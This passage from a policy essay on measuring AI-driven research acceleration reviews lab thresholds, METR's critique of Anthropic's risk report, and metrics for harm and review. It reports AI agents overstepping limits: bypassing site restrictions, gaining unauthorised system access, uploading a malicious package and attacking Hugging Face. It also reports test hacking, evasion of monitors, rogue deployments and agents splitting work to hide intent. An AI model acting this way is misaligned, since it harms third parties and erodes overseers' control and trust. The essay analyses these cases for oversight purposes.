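Completed work could therefore rise sharply without meeting the second condition. Suppose agents finish half of a company's research jobs, but progress from other sources slows and the overall pace stays the same. Under the July revision, this wouldn't count. Anthropic reasons that the trend might then continue instead of accelerating. It concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

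OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks AI self-improvement partly because it could create "new challenges for human control". Version 2 defines two levels, using job roles and the pace of progress. A model reaches "High" if, compared with 2024, it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it makes each generation of models arrive five times as fast for several months.

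*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online essay, argues that the pace test would trigger too late. At five times the normal pace, almost three years' progress would occur in the seven months before anyone declared the threshold crossed. The essay also criticizes OpenAI for not defining a generational improvement or saying how many months count as "several". It proposes that OpenAI halt when an independent body judges that METR's 50% time horizon has passed two months.

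That rule would measure work in completed tasks and would be much easier to check. But it would depend on tests with very long tasks, for which human completion times are least certain, and a model could pass it while being poor at choosing what to research.

OpenAI's definitions may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework in August, after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

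### METR's review of the February assessment

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Anthropic's models already passed most of its autonomy tests, so the tests could no longer show that a model fell short. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

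The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), five of the 16 respondents didn't initially choose the lowest answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question again.

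Anthropic also gave METR information about how staff used the model, examples of its mistakes, scores on a general index of capability, and some results from its monitoring for faster progress. METR considered this useful evidence of lower risk, but not enough to establish that the risk was very low. It had several objections:

- The lowest answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who put the chance at 1% and someone who put it at 45% would have given the same answer.
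- The survey told staff that it would help rule out a higher risk level, and asked about capabilities "we don't expect to see".
- Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it had only summaries of those conversations.
- The sample was small, and METR's trials had shown that developers judge AI's effect on their own work badly.
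- AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it, for example by running every experiment while people chose the direction.
- Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for other fields without arguing for it. METR thought this was probably right, but wanted evidence.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the fact that, after months of public use, there were no credible reports that the model had substantially automated any dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had had only the original report.

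The evidence from public use is reasonable, but it wasn't available when Anthropic released the model. A company can't justify a release by the absence of disasters afterward, so the next release decision would still need better evidence in advance.

METR recommended a larger survey with neutral wording, a description of how much each person had used the model, and an answer option such as "Very unlikely", meaning a chance below 1%. It also suggested tracking the efficiency of algorithms and spending on research inputs, which might show acceleration earlier. METR published two versions of its review and advises people to read the one that covers the report as first received, not the one that takes Anthropic's expected corrections into account.

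By August, Anthropic still rated the risk as low, but with less conviction, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated from figures in the private version of the report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

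Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Scores since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. No available measurement could show whether the factor was 1.97 or 2. METR tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

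On November 10, Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. Zinner explains that both statements can be true because the earlier one is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

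Zinner also found that Anthropic had added an admission to the filing that, in the past, it had identified a significant acceleration only after it happened. This is a strong reason to measure completed research as well as the pace of progress. A rise in the research that agents finish could show up while new models are still in development, but a faster pace shows up only once those models exist.

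### Harmful actions

The number of completed tasks is the wrong unit for measuring harm, because a single action in a failed task can do damage. Suppose one in every 100,000 actions by an agent is harmful. A company whose agents attempt 1,000 tasks of 100 actions each should expect one harmful action, even if the agents complete 90% of the tasks. If they attempt 100,000 such tasks, the company should expect 100 harmful actions, even if they complete only 30%.

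Some harmful actions also make completion more likely. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its own web tool.

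A completion count can reward an agent for getting around such a restriction, since an agent that stops there may fail its task. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact, but it still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

Anthropic considers four earlier incidents more serious. In each, Claude gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems during a cybersecurity test. The instructions described the test as a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected the test to the internet. Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard evidence that the systems were real and showed what Anthropic calls recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions "in the narrow pursuit of a task". In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 went to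 great lengths to upload a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed.

A better measure of this risk is the number of harmful actions per opportunity for harm, reported separately by level of severity and access. The choice of denominator matters as much here as it does for code share. Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet during a cybersecurity test, or one incident per 47,000 transcripts. It later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found the same three and a fourth, or one per 120 million. The second rate makes Claude look about 2,500 times safer, mainly because most of the added transcripts offered little or no opportunity for this kind of harm.

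Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have "extensive access to sensitive assets", and that have at least a moderate capacity to pursue goals by themselves and deceive people. A system can meet that description without being good at finishing its assigned work.

The ability to complete long tasks matters for harm that takes planning. In its first Frontier Risk Report, METR found that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation. Hiding a large one would require an agent to complete many steps without being caught, so time horizons and similar measures help to estimate how soon that might become possible, though they are of little use for predicting a single reckless action.

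### Loss of effective review

Output can also grow until people no longer know what their agents are doing. Counts of fragments such as lines and tokens are useful for tracking this risk, because someone has to check every line, action or transcript, whether or not the job succeeded.

Anthropic first scanned the 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026). A person who spent one minute on each flagged transcript would need about 77 years of full-time work. Anthropic had little choice but to use AI, although this meant relying on a Claude model to find other Claude models' misbehaviour. An earlier AI-assisted search, covering far fewer transcripts, had missed the set that contained the fourth incident.

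Automated monitoring also gets more expensive as agents generate more tokens. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). If that percentage stays the same, doubling the number of tokens doubles the cost of monitoring them, even if the agents complete no more jobs.

The unaided completion rate can be misleading because it can rise when reviewers read less of the work. Suppose a team's agents merge 10,000 lines a week, and its reviewers have time to read 3,000 of them carefully. If output doubles while the reviewers' hours stay the same, the share they can read carefully falls from 30% to 15%. They will probably correct fewer jobs, so the unaided completion rate will rise. Lines merged per hour of review would double, which would show that review isn't keeping up with output.

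The number of agents matters separately from the volume of text. Several agents can split a job so that each one's log looks harmless, and someone who reads the logs one at a time may miss what the group is doing. Kahn reports a real case of agents acting as a group, in which OpenAI agents that had broken out of a test environment attacked Hugging Face.

Volume is still only a rough guide to how hard the work is to review. Much of today's monitoring involves reading the reasoning that models write as they work. METR found in the spring that the most advanced models relied on such reasoning for hard tasks. It also had one of its researchers play a misbehaving AI inside Anthropic. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but would have been caught almost immediately if the monitors had also covered the researcher's notes.

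By September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was warning that this kind of monitoring was becoming less reliable. Advanced models can manipulate their written reasoning, and can sometimes complete complex tasks without writing any. An agent that works without written reasoning would produce fewer tokens and be harder to check. Pachocki expects AI progress to be increasingly "bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring". A token count should therefore come with an estimate of how much of the agents' reasoning people or monitors can read.

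### Several measures together, and what they cost

The rate of unaided completion can rise for good or bad reasons, and other measures help to tell them apart. If the rate goes from 20% to 35% while reviewers spend as long as before on each change and the number of faults found after merging doesn't rise, the agents have probably improved. If review time per change has halved, reviewers may be checking less carefully. If harmful actions have become more common, the agents may be finishing jobs by ignoring restrictions.

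An AI company could therefore publish a short set of figures: the time-weighted share of all its research that AI completed unaided, broken down by phase; the pace of progress in its models; harmful actions by severity and level of access; and output per hour of human review, along with the share of output that nobody checked. Outsiders could compare companies only if they all used the same definitions. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* calls for common measurements and protocols for reporting incidents.

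The most obvious problem with publishing detailed figures on how agents speed up research is that they could help competitors do the same. That was Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's assessment. The redactions covered forecasts for future models, so the public can't check the expectations behind Anthropic's November announcement. Publishing totals and giving outside reviewers the details would reduce the problem, but everyone else would still have to trust the reviewers.

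Any published figure can also become a target. Staff can raise unaided completion by giving agents easier jobs, splitting work or approving it unread. Agents can inflate it too. METR found that in some apparently successful runs on long tasks, the agent had hacked the test or otherwise cheated. Publishing several measures makes inflation harder to hide, since a team that approves work unread will show less review time per change. But it also lets companies pick the most flattering numbers, so they should commit in advance to which measures they will publish.

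It is harder to keep companies from grading themselves because they hold the data. The essay criticising OpenAI's threshold points out that self-improvement was the only tracked category in GPT-5.5's system card with no external evaluators. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review of the February report, but it made no redactions and let METR say publicly that a review was under way. For the November reviews, METR describes only a right to redact non-public information.

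Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a risk report when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and redactions prevent readers from judging the conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and its November announcement was about expected progress rather than any existing model, so it is unclear whether the announcement triggers the requirement. Requiring a review of every risk report, whatever Anthropic concludes about its models, would remove the doubt.
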